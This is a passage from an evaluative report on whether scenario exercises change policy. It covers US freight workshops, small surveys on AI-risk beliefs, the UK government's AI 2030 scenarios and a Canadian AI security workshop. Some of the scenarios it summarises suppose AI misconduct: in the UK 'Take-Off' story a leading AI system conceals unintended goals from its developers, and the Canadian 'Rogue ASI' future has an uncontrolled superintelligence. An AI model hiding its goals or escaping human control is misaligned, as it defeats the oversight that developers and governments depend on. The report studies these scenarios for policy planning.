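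Kuhn and Sniezek's study had the stronger design, because Schoemaker used no control group. But the MBA students knew more about their subject, which may also explain the difference. A vivid story can make people more confident in a forecast about an unfamiliar subject, but it may lead people who already have firm expectations to notice how many other outcomes are possible.

In the third student experiment, from 2013, Meissner and Wulf found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same option is described as a gain or a loss. The students also rated their decisions as better, but this rating has the same weakness as an exit survey.

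### How a single scenario changes a judgement

Random changes in judgement are unlikely to follow the content of a scenario, so the best evidence of a real effect is the direction of the changes after the morning session. Phadnis and colleagues classed an investment as useful in a scenario if the group gave it at least an average share of the points and its share of the points was at least three times its share of the vetoes. They classed investments as wasteful by the same rule in reverse.

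In Study II the experts changed 288 of 404 judgements after working with one scenario. Of these changes, 47.2 per cent were in favour of the investment and the rest were against it. The change was in favour in 39 of the 62 changed judgements about useful investments (62.9 per cent) and against in 48 of the 70 about wasteful ones (68.6 per cent). Study I gave similar results.

The researchers put the probability of each gap arising by chance below 0.001, but an ordinary binomial calculation from their printed counts gives roughly 0.01, which is weaker evidence of a real link. The link is also loose, because more than a third of the changed judgements about useful investments became less favourable. It may also be partly circular. The group's votes decided which investments counted as useful, and the same people filled in the questionnaire soon afterwards, so some of them may have repeated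 what they had just argued for.

Experts were less likely to change judgements they were already certain about. In Study I they changed 36.3 per cent of the judgements they had made with the highest confidence, compared with almost seven in ten of the others. In Study II they changed 36.5 per cent of the judgements they had been certain about and 76 per cent of the rest. The researchers acknowledge that part of the difference comes from the scale, because an expert who is already certain that the host should build a rail line cannot become more favourable to it. They also suggest that people tend to discount a scenario that contradicts what they firmly expect.

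If this second explanation is right, changing decisions will be harder, because senior people often hold firm views on their own field. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that scenarios for experienced executives may need to be much more elaborate, with convincing arguments for how each future could come about.

### A shift towards flexible options

Study III was about how to invest rather than whether to invest. At the US Department of Transportation, 27 experts chose one of four investment strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ocean ports. The least flexible strategy was to carry out specific projects. The most flexible was to set aside money for that type of infrastructure without specifying the projects.

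Before the workshop, the experts chose the least flexible strategy in 229 of 351 cases (65.2 per cent). After seeing all the scenarios, they chose it in 176 (50.1 per cent). Choices of the second most flexible strategy, which committed money to regions but not to particular projects, rose from 43 to 81, and choices of the most flexible one rose from 26 to 40.

This result comes closest to a change of policy, because a government that keeps its options open will spend differently. But the experts may have learned which answer the organisers preferred. The researchers pointed out in the questionnaire that the strategies differed in flexibility. The MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *Future Freight Flows Workshop Planning Guide*, which the team wrote from its experience of the workshops, recommends opening the day with examples of badly wrong forecasts. It also advises hosts to make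 flexible commitments to investments that would pay off in only some futures. If the federal workshop followed this pattern, attentive participants would have known by the afternoon that it was meant to teach flexibility.

Even so, the experts chose the least flexible strategy half the time. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that many may have wanted work to begin immediately in any future because American roads and bridges were in such poor repair.

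### From a recommendation to a road

A change in the experts' recommendations does not necessarily change investment. The experts were advisers and bore no responsibility for the outcome. The facilitators typically told them to ignore where the money would come from and when, and the voting took no account of cost, so a project that every group favoured could still be unaffordable. To act on the advice, the host would have to fit it into its long-range plan, find the money and persuade politicians who had not spent a day considering scenarios for 2037.

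The project's final report, the National Academies' *Strategic Issues Facing Transportation, Volume 1* (2013), says that fitting the results into established planning is "more daunting" than teaching agencies to run workshops themselves. It says planners can use the experts' arguments to adjust how they value each project, or turn the votes into a score for how well a project holds up across scenarios and add this score to their existing criteria.

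The hosts used the results in planning. In anonymous testimonials collected by the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, one organisation reported that it had listed the solutions and assessed which it could carry out. Another had used the techniques in a 50-year transport vision. A third had identified one bundle of highway routes as a clear priority, and had then tried to involve its freight advisory committee more closely in funding questions. Minnesota designed its February 2011 workshop to feed a planning project already under way, and used the output there. According to the Mid-America Freight Coalition's *MnDOT Future Freight Scenario Planning Workshop* (2013), it held another workshop in June 2013 with the same four scenarios and more than 60 participants. Minnesota presumably found the first workshop worthwhile.

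Washington State provided the most detailed account. Ivanov explains in the webinar slides that federal forecasters expected truck traffic to grow rapidly along the north–south Interstate 5. Participants who thought mainly about highways came to see that the east–west rail lines and waterways would matter in every scenario. This fits the growing confidence in the Columbia and Snake rivers that the researchers had measured. The department used the workshop and more than 150 company interviews about near-term trends to prepare its 2014 freight plan. The workshop therefore contributed to a planning document, the third of the five levels, though nobody has shown how the plan would have differed without it.

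Neither Ivanov nor the testimonials name a project that the state built, cancelled or redesigned as a result of the workshops. These accounts date from within about three years of them, and Ivanov notes that planners work on projects that nobody will build for ten years or more. An evaluator could now start from the workshop's more unusual results. For example, the National Academies record that the Washington State groups heavily vetoed a rail line between Grays Harbor and Chehalis in all four scenarios. If the state had been planning to upgrade the line and then dropped the plan, the minutes might show whether anyone mentioned the vote.

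Ivanov concluded that transport departments need procedures for using this kind of knowledge when they make decisions. Federal guidance still asked states for a 20-year forecast. Ivanov also thought that several smaller events with more senior supply-chain experts might have produced better information than one large workshop. The MIT team observed that workshops went better when the host took a larger part in planning them. That fits the argument for commissioned exercises, but the team did not define success and was judging its own events.

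Phadnis and colleagues describe two firms that reached the fifth level, carrying out a decision, after considering scenarios. The delivery firm UPS bought the shop chain Mail Boxes Etc. in 2001 after its managers had considered a scenario of a deregulated, globalised market. The other firm was a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered scenarios in which they could not rely on Enron for growth and had reduced their dependence on it, so the credit union survived Enron's collapse. Phadnis and colleagues call these examples anecdotal, and firms that used scenarios and then changed nothing are rarely cited as examples.

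### Two small tests about AI

Unlike the freight workshops, the pilot study *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* had a control group. A researcher on AI arms races recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel linked to LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss AI risk. About half of them, chosen at random, first read a short crisis scenario in which they were the US president. A Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly, China would soon give the AI control of its systems, including the military, and the US national security team unanimously recommended an immediate strike. When asked whether they would authorise the strike, 38 per cent of this group said yes.

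All 42 then estimated the probability of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China in the next 100 years. Readers of the crisis gave higher estimates for each:

| Event | Without the scenario | With the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
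| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

The combined p-value was 0.040. With only about 21 people in each group, a few unusual answers could account for much of the gap. Participants were also forecasting cooperation, not saying whether they supported it. After reading about a crisis, someone may think a pause is more likely because governments tend to act when frightened, without being any more in favour of one. But random assignment deals with the fluctuation that makes the freight results hard to interpret, and it took almost no extra effort, because the control group only had to answer the questions without reading the story.

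The second test was larger but had no control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on 11 March 2026. The event was a talk rather than a scenario exercise, since nobody played a role, compared futures or tested a plan. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

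Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Only 35 people changed their answer, 29 upwards and 6 downwards. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93 per cent, which left little room for an increase, and it rose to 96 per cent.

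Fewer people changed their answers after Soares's talk than in the freight workshops, yet the average moved. Soares argued for one conclusion, whereas the freight scenarios favoured different investments, pulling experts in different directions. An exercise that presents a single alarming AI crisis is more like the talk, so its organisers could expect the average to move. Organisers who use several contrasting scenarios need to track individual answers.

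People new to the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates. Among the 15 who had heard or read only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. This resembles the freight experts' reluctance to give up judgements they were certain of, although familiarity differs from certainty. An official who has decades of experience but is new to AI might therefore change their mind about AI more readily than about their own field.

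Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience had chosen to attend an event with a provocative title, and that people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk straight after hearing the case for it. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. The researchers surveyed people only on the day, so the change may not have lasted.

Neither test involved a group working through an AI crisis for hours, as players do in a tabletop exercise. The organisers of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI for officials and other decision-makers, have not published their evaluation of participants. If such a game has more applicants than places, its organisers could choose the players at random and use the other applicants as a comparison group.

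## The UK government's AI 2030 scenarios

Experts answered the same questions before and after the freight workshops, so researchers could see which opinions had changed. By contrast, the evidence on the UK government's AI scenarios consists mostly of reports by the office that wrote them, statements to Parliament by ministers and officials, and one department's account of how it adapted them.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five scenarios for 2030 during 2023, published the full report in April 2025 and issued a new set in June 2026. Its head, Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the office is independent of the science department and gives "science advice for policy" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). GO-Science can therefore describe a future in which AI takes many office jobs, but it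 runs no retraining programme that it could change in response. If the scenarios affect a decision, it will usually be in a department that tests its own plans against them, and so commissions a small exercise of its own.

### From 32 combinations to five stories

GO-Science did its research between April and September 2023, according to *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023). GO-Science wrote this paper for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023 about the risks of the most advanced AI systems.

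GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) explains its method in full. The team listed 27 things that were both important to the future of AI and hard to predict, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each, the team described two extreme outcomes for 2030. On access, for example, a few large companies might control the leading systems, or small firms and open-source developers might run their own. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 32 possible futures. That is too many to test a policy against in an afternoon, whereas Wack's grid for Shell's French subsidiary had only four, which a manager can remember.

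The team reduced the number of combinations using morphological analysis, which means checking each outcome against every other to find pairs that could not plausibly occur together. An implausible pair rules out every combination that contains it. For example, if the team had decided that AI could not be both weak and very widely used, the other three uncertainties would still be open, so that pair would eliminate 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 combinations. Four such pairs can be enough to leave 13, the number GO-Science had left.

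Experts then voted on the 13, which helped GO-Science pick five that were diverse and interesting. These criteria suit stories meant to stretch people's thinking, but they don't reflect how likely each future is.

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, developers release very capable open-source systems, and misuse and accidents cause serious harm. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, technology firms sell narrower systems that start to replace workers, which provokes a public backlash. In AI "Wild West", a wide range of groups, including authoritarian states, have many moderately capable systems. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, people and businesses quickly come to depend on highly capable systems, one of which may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully. In AI Disappoints, progress is slower than many expected and investors look elsewhere.

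GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score for access means systems are open to many developers and users.

| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Capability | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
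| Global cooperation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The choice of these five scenarios affects how well a policy does when officials test it. Safety is poor in both scenarios with open access and scores 4 or 5 in all three with controlled access, so a proposal to restrict open-source models would tend to do well. Global cooperation never scores above 3, so officials cannot use the set to test whether a policy would still be needed if countries worked together closely.

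### The summit and the first run-through

GO-Science acknowledges that, to meet the summit deadline, experts developed and reviewed the scenarios so quickly that the team may have missed some evidence or perspectives. The scenarios' influence on the summit is harder to show. *Future risks of frontier AI* came out in October 2023 as an annex to the government's discussion paper on AI risks, and it introduced the five scenarios to anyone preparing for the summit. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), McLean described the main paper as a sort of "call to arms" and her office's annex as "a piece of honest brokerage" between experts who disagreed. Delegates may well have read about the scenarios in the annex, but that would be an effect on attention, the first of the five levels.

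When McLean gave this evidence on 28 November 2023, she said that permanent secretaries, the civil servants who head departments, had first run through the scenarios the previous Friday, about three weeks after the summit. By then the government had announced the AI Safety Institute, which studies and tests advanced AI and is now called the AI Security Institute. A committee member recalled that two taskforces had preceded the institute that year. The run-through came too late to have led to the summit or the institute.

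The annex could have played a small part earlier. In it, GO-Science noted that there were no universally agreed measures of dangerous AI characteristics and that such measures would be helpful. McLean told the committee that part of the institute's job was to work out how to measure what might go wrong. But GO-Science drew the point about measures from its evidence review, so the government could have acted on it without the five stories.

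The permanent secretaries worked in three groups. McLean said it was "not a proper experiment" because no group repeated what another had done, so nobody could separate the effect of a scenario from the quirks of a group. She thought the "Wild West" had probably challenged them most. One person was content to let the market sort out a crowd of AI suppliers, while another thought regulators would have to be very clever and design AI systems to regulate the others. The scenario usefully brought out a disagreement about regulation among some of the country's most senior officials, but McLean didn't describe any change in their opinions. The session was also part of a day reserved for AI at which she gave a talk, so even a change of mind might have come from something other than the scenarios.

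McLean hoped to use the scenarios "right across Whitehall in the coming year". When the Lords Science and Technology Committee asked her in October 2024 how the use of AI in government had progressed, she said teams had solved some problems but could not share their solutions because departments had different and ageing IT systems. A scenario workshop does little about an obstacle like this, since officials already know about it and need money and time to remove it.

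### Why the stories leave out British policy

GO-Science wrote the scenarios "policy off", meaning that the British government introduces no new AI policy in any of them. A department can then add its own proposal and see what changes. The invented health ministry, for example, might want to know whether hospitals should need a licence to use AI for ranking patients. If a scenario already included a strict British regulator that had prevented accidents, the licence would look unnecessary. If the regulator had failed, the licence might look useless. Leaving British policy out also lets the health, defence and education departments use the same five scenarios.

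The scenarios assume that the government does nothing until 2030, which GO-Science concedes is implausible, and this makes them gloomier than a forecast would be. GO-Science deliberately included no largely benign scenario in the first set because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action. Almost any sensible proposal will look like an improvement on these five scenarios, so officials can learn more by testing two rival proposals against them and comparing the results than by testing one alone.

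The scenarios leave out only British policy, though, and other governments act throughout. In the most extreme of the 2026 stories, for example, the United States has drawn its leading AI companies into a public-private partnership. In another, allied countries have agreed on safety standards. This works well for testing British policies that respond to events abroad, but less well for policies meant to influence them, such as a diplomatic campaign for those standards, because the writers have already decided how the negotiations end.

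### Backcasting, stress tests and shocks

GO-Science recommends three ways to use the scenarios. The first, backcasting, starts from a future that officials want. They write a short description of it as it would look in 2030, then work backwards along a timeline, asking at each date what must already have happened. The health ministry, for example, might want every hospital to be able to return to nurses' judgement within an hour if the patient-ranking system fails. Hospitals would have to practise in 2029, so the ministry would need money for drills in the 2028 budget, and before that somebody would need the power to order the switch. The officials then separate the steps they control, such as the budget, from those they can only influence, such as the supplier's willingness to warn hospitals about updates. GO-Science advises working backwards because people tend to assume that present arrangements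 are permanent.

Officials must first agree on the future they want. None of the five original scenarios was meant to be desirable, so a department had to write its own. People also disagree about which future they prefer. GO-Science had a research company discuss the scenarios with 32 members of the public, who preferred AI Disappoints because it did not frighten them. Some were comfortable with wasting money on AI if that avoided the risks. McLean liked this scenario least because she thought unreliable AI would send everyone back to Excel spreadsheets and Google.

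In the second method, stress testing, officials fill in a grid with the five scenarios across the top and four questions down the side. What in this scenario makes the policy easier or harder to deliver? Would people in 2030 call it a success or a failure? Who gains and who loses? What should the department start, stop or change now? Suppose the ministry plans to make AI suppliers give notice before they update a patient-ranking system. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, where a few technology firms control the systems, a clause in a few contracts would cover most hospitals. In the "Wild West", some hospitals might use systems they had adapted from free software, with no supplier to give notice. The ministry could then require hospitals to record and test every new version, which would be a decision effect if it made the change because of the grid.

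The third method tests a plan against sudden events, which GO-Science calls shocks. It distinguishes policies that officials expect to work, trends they expect to continue, and events they do not expect at all. In its example of a policy that fails, the government and the leading AI companies agree on a system of safety checks, which breaks down because nobody can evaluate a very general AI across all its uses. Officials ask whether the shock would make each scenario more or less likely and what they would need to have ready.

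The results are a timeline, a filled-in grid and a list of contingency measures. All three belong to the third level at best, and they can move beyond it only if someone with a budget acts on them.

### A new set in 2026

The full report is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025, when its evidence, mostly from 2023, was more than a year old. GO-Science had warned that parts of it might soon become dated. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which GO-Science produced with the AI Security Institute and the science department, cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The length of software task that the best systems could complete alone about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

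The team kept much the same method but rewrote the evidence and all the stories. It separated job losses from the uncertainty about how widely people use AI, making six uncertainties instead of five. The old category had made it difficult to describe a country that uses AI everywhere and still has plenty of work for people. The team also changed what the scores mean, so readers cannot compare the new ones directly with the old. A capability score of 1 now describes systems far more capable than those of 2026.

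In two of the new scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows. In the next two, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues until AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. People keep control of most tasks in Augmented Growth and the economy booms, whereas in Transformation Economy AI displaces much of the office workforce and most of the profits go abroad. In the fifth, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything and the leading system conceals goals that its developers did not intend. GO-Science added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities, so officials no longer have to start backcasting from a set of bad futures.

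Take-Off also changes the result of a stress test. An official who tested a ban on releasing open-source models against the first set of scenarios would have found it useful in both of the least safe futures. In Take-Off the ban would do little about the main danger, because notable developers have already stopped releasing their models openly and the deceptive system belongs to the American partnership. Officials therefore have good reason to ask which futures a set leaves out before they trust the result. GO-Science acknowledges one such omission in the new scenarios, which generally assume that more capable AI will spread faster, although law, habit or lack of access might hold it back.

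### How widely departments have used them

GO-Science states that the first scenarios "have been used widely across government and are in regular demand". Its web page *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* offers civil servants training, a monthly introductory session with slots to discuss individual projects, and sometimes more in-depth support for priority projects. GO-Science will therefore usually hear from teams that want to use the scenarios, but not necessarily from teams that later changed a policy because of them.

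Many departments appear to have at least seen the scenarios. About twenty government bodies took part in groups and workshops for the first set, and thirteen took part in workshops for the second. Some participants will take the scenarios back to their own teams. But helping to write a scenario is different from testing a policy with it, and the word "used" could cover both. Officials could also meet GO-Science's aim of making the new set a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government without changing any particular decision, for example by referring to the same five futures in meetings.

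Outside government, the new scenarios mainly received attention. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), an article for public servants, summarises the stories and the recommended methods but names no department that had used them. In India, the Financial Express drew on the scenarios for *AI and 2030*, an explainer about how AI might affect work, the economy and energy.

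The best evidence of use is the one worked example that GO-Science published with the new scenarios, an adaptation by the Department of Health and Social Care. It is not evidence about the 2023 scenarios, because the department worked with six uncertainties and with Augmented Growth, neither of which existed in that version. The department must therefore have had the new material before publication, and it took part in the workshops that helped to produce it. The public has to rely mostly on GO-Science's word for the claim that officials had already used the 2023 scenarios widely.

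### The health department's version

The health department wanted to test its current strategies, find where they might fail, and identify actions that would work in several futures. It called the project a futures thinking "deep dive". GO-Science's report describes three phases.

In the first, the department adapted the uncertainties to health and social care. It assumed that AI's capability would be high instead of treating it as uncertain, because it thought the important question for the sector was how Britain would deploy, govern and profit from AI. It also reinterpreted four of the other uncertainties. Access, for example, came to mean whether the health system had the infrastructure to use AI at scale, and global cooperation came to include whether Britain would build or buy its AI.

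In the second phase, it chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and extended each further into the future. It examined all three under the same headings, which made it possible to compare them. The strategic headings, such as readiness and national control, came first, followed by the effects on hospitals, social care, patients, staff and equality.

In the third phase, the team interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, officials and people from the AI industry, asking whether the scenarios were credible and complete and what each might mean for health and care. The team then removed names from the transcripts, labelled each passage by subject and looked for recurring themes. This labelling, called coding, makes it harder for a team to consider only the comments it likes.

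The published account ends with the team using the results to refine the scenarios. Interviewing outsiders improved the scenarios, and the department's staff probably learned a lot from doing it. But the account describes how the department prepared to test its strategies in much more detail than what the test found. It names no strategy that failed in one of the scenarios, and no budget, rule or plan that the department changed afterwards. The School of International Futures found a similar gap in 2021, when policy-makers valued foresight but few people could connect it to a particular decision.

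The department's choice of three scenarios also limited what the exercise could test. Suppose it planned to run outpatient clinics with far fewer administrative staff because AI would do the work. The plan could look technically feasible in all three scenarios, because AI is highly capable in each. The department left out Slow Burn, in which the clinics would be short of staff because AI still needs people to step in from time to time and public opposition deters some organisations from using it in healthcare. The department's assumption that AI will be highly capable may turn out to be right, since AI has improved quickly. But hospitals could still be slow to adopt a very capable system, and a team that wants to find a plan's weak points should include at least one scenario that contradicts what it already believes.

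### Traces in Parliament and the budget

Ministers had several opportunities to bring up the scenarios. In October 2025, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan answered a question about AI and strategic competition by saying that the government continuously assesses AI's implications, "including through" the AI Security Institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Parallel Parliament also reproduces a January 2026 exchange in which a member of the Lords asked how the government would prepare Britain for rapidly advancing AI. Lord Leong, answering for the government, pointed to the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the institute. Twelve days later, Baroness Berger asked what assessment the government had made of when superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities, would arrive. Leong replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030,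 and again named the institute.

A minister would understandably cite the institute, which has staff and work to describe. The scenarios were also badly suited to Berger's question. GO-Science gives no probabilities for them, so they contain no official view on when superintelligence will come. A minister could have used them to say that the government was preparing for several possibilities, but that would have been a weaker answer in a debate. The lack of any mention of the scenarios in Parliament is weak evidence that officials never used them.

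A citation in a strategy, consultation or audit report would be better evidence, but many of GO-Science's conclusions are too general to trace into later documents. In its first report, it identified reducing bias in AI, improving people's AI skills and strengthening international collaboration as "low regret" areas where action should help in any future. A government would probably have promised all three without any scenarios, so finding them in a strategy wouldn't show that the scenarios had influenced it.

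In October 2026, four months after the new scenarios appeared, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and industry. The new scenarios had made job losses a separate uncertainty, but the timing alone doesn't show that they led to the funding. GO-Science's June report already mentions an official Future of Work Unit and a forthcoming AI Economics Institute, so the government was evidently planning to study the subject before the scenarios came out. The Treasury's announcement also gives working people's worries about their jobs as a reason for the money. The scenarios might have strengthened the case inside government, but the announcement can be explained without them.

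The National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks, would be a good place to look for a future effect. In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Take-Off, published that June, describes such a scenario in detail. If loss of control enters the register, an evaluator could compare the wording with Take-Off and ask the officials who drafted the entry what they had read. Any influence may soon become hard to trace. By September 2026 a House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), was addressed to Narayan at the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so ministers had reorganised the science department within three months of its helping to produce the new scenarios.

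On this evidence, the scenarios have clearly reached only the first level, attention. Permanent secretaries discussed them, departments helped write them, and one department spent considerable effort adapting them. Some officials' beliefs have probably changed too, but nobody has published research that measured this, and the health department began its project by assuming an answer to one of the questions the scenarios leave open. That project comes closest to the third level. If the department published the strategies it tested, with the passages it rewrote and its reasons, readers could judge whether the exercise had gone beyond awareness.

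## Canada's AI and national security workshop

Canada's Privy Council Office serves the prime minister and cabinet, so it works much closer to decisions than the Government Office for Science, which depends on other departments to take up its scenarios. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office and the think tank CIGI held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI company staff. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it, so CIGI's summary does not show whether any participant had the power to change a budget or a plan.

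Mark Carney had become prime minister less than two weeks earlier and had just called an election, so ministers were unlikely to take up a new subject before the vote at the end of April.

### Five scenarios for 2030

CIGI's organisers sent participants a background paper in advance that combined three uncertainties: how fast AI improves (five paths, from a stall to exponential growth), whether people can reliably control it, and whether many developers, a few or only one work at the frontier. This gives 30 possible futures (5 × 2 × 3). The British team had let experts vote on which futures to keep, but the Canadian organisers picked five that they thought would bring out serious and neglected security risks. They leaned towards fast progress because governments are least prepared for it.

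| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who controls the leading systems | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than in 2026 | Many companies in many countries | Criminals and terrorists misuse widely available AI |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks, and perhaps one breakthrough from superintelligence | Many companies and states | Countries adopt AI too slowly and fall behind, or too fast and lose human influence over decisions |
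| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Two or more rival companies or governments | War between them |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | One company or government | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Superintelligence | Nobody | Human extinction |

The organisers left out futures in which AI stops at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the level of a human expert in nearly all mental work. They expected that many fast copies of such a system would soon produce superintelligence. They also thought it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence by 2030, but they kept the Hypercompetition and Hyperpower scenarios because some companies and policy-makers are aiming for that control.

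Participants discussed seven versions of the scenarios, because the rivals in Hypercompetition could be companies or states, and the Hyperpower could be the United States or China. In the discussion of American control, several people thought the greatest danger was that a rival might start a nuclear war to stop the United States before its lead became too large. Participants who considered Chinese control saw no benefits. Several of them trusted the United States more because it was Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested that Canada should hope to be on its good side. A planner could have turned that answer into a useful stress test by asking which Canadian security plans would fail if the alliance weakened.

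### What the workshop recommended

CIGI's overarching finding is that governments must start preparing now for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Because the stakes are so high, CIGI argues, a government without a plan would be irresponsible even if the chance were only 5 per cent. But the organisers had put superintelligence into three of the five scenarios, so participants were very likely to conclude that governments should prepare for it. The report's emphasis on international cooperation was not new, since its lead writer, Duncan Cass-Beggs, had co-written a proposal for an international convention on global AI risks in 2024.

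The more specific recommendations were to:

- promote reliable and controllable AI, and help workers who lose their jobs to it
- keep AI that could help attackers cause a catastrophe out of their hands, and strengthen cyber and biological defences
- limit the use of AI in sensitive areas such as nuclear launch, critical infrastructure and personal companionship
- negotiate arms control between the leading AI powers
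- prevent any single company, leader or country from taking control of the most powerful systems
- prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable

In the closing session, participants also proposed an "AI mission office", international monitoring of AI capabilities with agreed triggers for action, and AI incident reporting with protections for whistleblowers.

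The writers hoped only to "stimulate and enrich discussion among policy makers and the broader public". They called the findings preliminary and included measures that were politically impossible at the time, reasoning that a crisis can suddenly make such measures acceptable. By this standard, raising awareness would be a success, and a recommendation that nobody had acted on by 2026 might still be useful later. But a broad invitation to discuss the future did not give the Privy Council Office a particular decision to make. This was also the weakness of Shell's global scenarios.

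The workshop report cites an OECD paper from February 2026, so CIGI published it at least ten months after the workshop. CIGI gave no reason for the delay. By then, a public consultation on a new national AI strategy had ended. The strategy's main themes were public by April, according to *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed*, from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. Participants had seen a draft of the report and could have used its ideas earlier, but officials who had not attended had little time to read it before the government settled the strategy.

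### What Canada did afterwards

The first budget after the workshop came in November 2025. Almost 90 per cent of its direct funding for AI had already been announced, according to *Reflections on Canada's 2025 Federal Budget* (2025) by The Dais, a Toronto policy institute. The Dais thought the government was waiting for the results of its consultation.

On 4 June 2026 the government launched the strategy, AI for All. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), a 50-page document, does not mention the workshop, AGI or superintelligence. It cites a finding that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but treats this as a sign of low trust, which discourages people from using AI.

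The strategy most closely matches the workshop's advice on promoting reliable AI. The government wants to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034, and it plans more training for workers and a certificate for trustworthy products. The 2026 budget added C$1 billion over five years for a new body to lead the adoption of AI in public services, according to Biometric Update's *Canada announces $1B in funding for digital overhaul of public services* (2026). The government had ample economic reasons to do all this without a security workshop. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) reports that Canada was among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale and that the government hoped for an extra C$200 billion of growth.

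The strategy also provides $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the AI minister, reports that the institute launched in November 2024, four months before the workshop, and that its first $50 million came from the 2024 budget. The workshop could therefore have influenced only the second $50 million.

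Another possible sign of influence is the funding for LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada is investing $150 million in it and Germany €100 million, according to *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the 2026 budget by the law firm Gowling WLG. CIGI had named Bengio's approach as one possible way to keep AI under control, but Bengio is one of the most famous AI researchers and could make the case to ministers without CIGI's help.

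The government promises to work with leading AI companies and foreign partners to protect critical systems from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI". It will also test Canadian technology for cyber defence with the police and intelligence agencies. Blakes' *Canada’s AI for All Strategy*, another law firm's summary, presents these plans as complementing a newly enacted cybersecurity law. The promise to protect critical systems is the part of the strategy closest to the workshop's concerns. An evaluator could ask the officials who drafted it whether any of them attended the Ottawa workshop.

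The strategy does not list areas where AI should be limited, although the government promises safer chatbots and human oversight of important decisions in public services. Chatbots had become a political issue for other reasons. Osman (2026) reported on the strategy in The Logic, a Canadian business news site, beside a photograph of mourners in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the site of a shooting by someone who had had troubling conversations with ChatGPT.

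The workshop's more ambitious international ideas had even less visible effect. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to share AI models, computing power and safety standards, and the strategy includes a promise to expand it. But the alliance is between friendly countries, and is partly meant to reduce their dependence on dominant technology companies. CIGI's writers had wanted agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, and hoped that other countries would do the preparatory work if those two were unwilling.

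The strategy's "AI Missions Program" funds large projects of public benefit, starting with $200 million for health. Its name resembles the "AI mission office" that a participant had proposed for meetings like the workshop, but the two have different purposes, so the similar wording can mislead.

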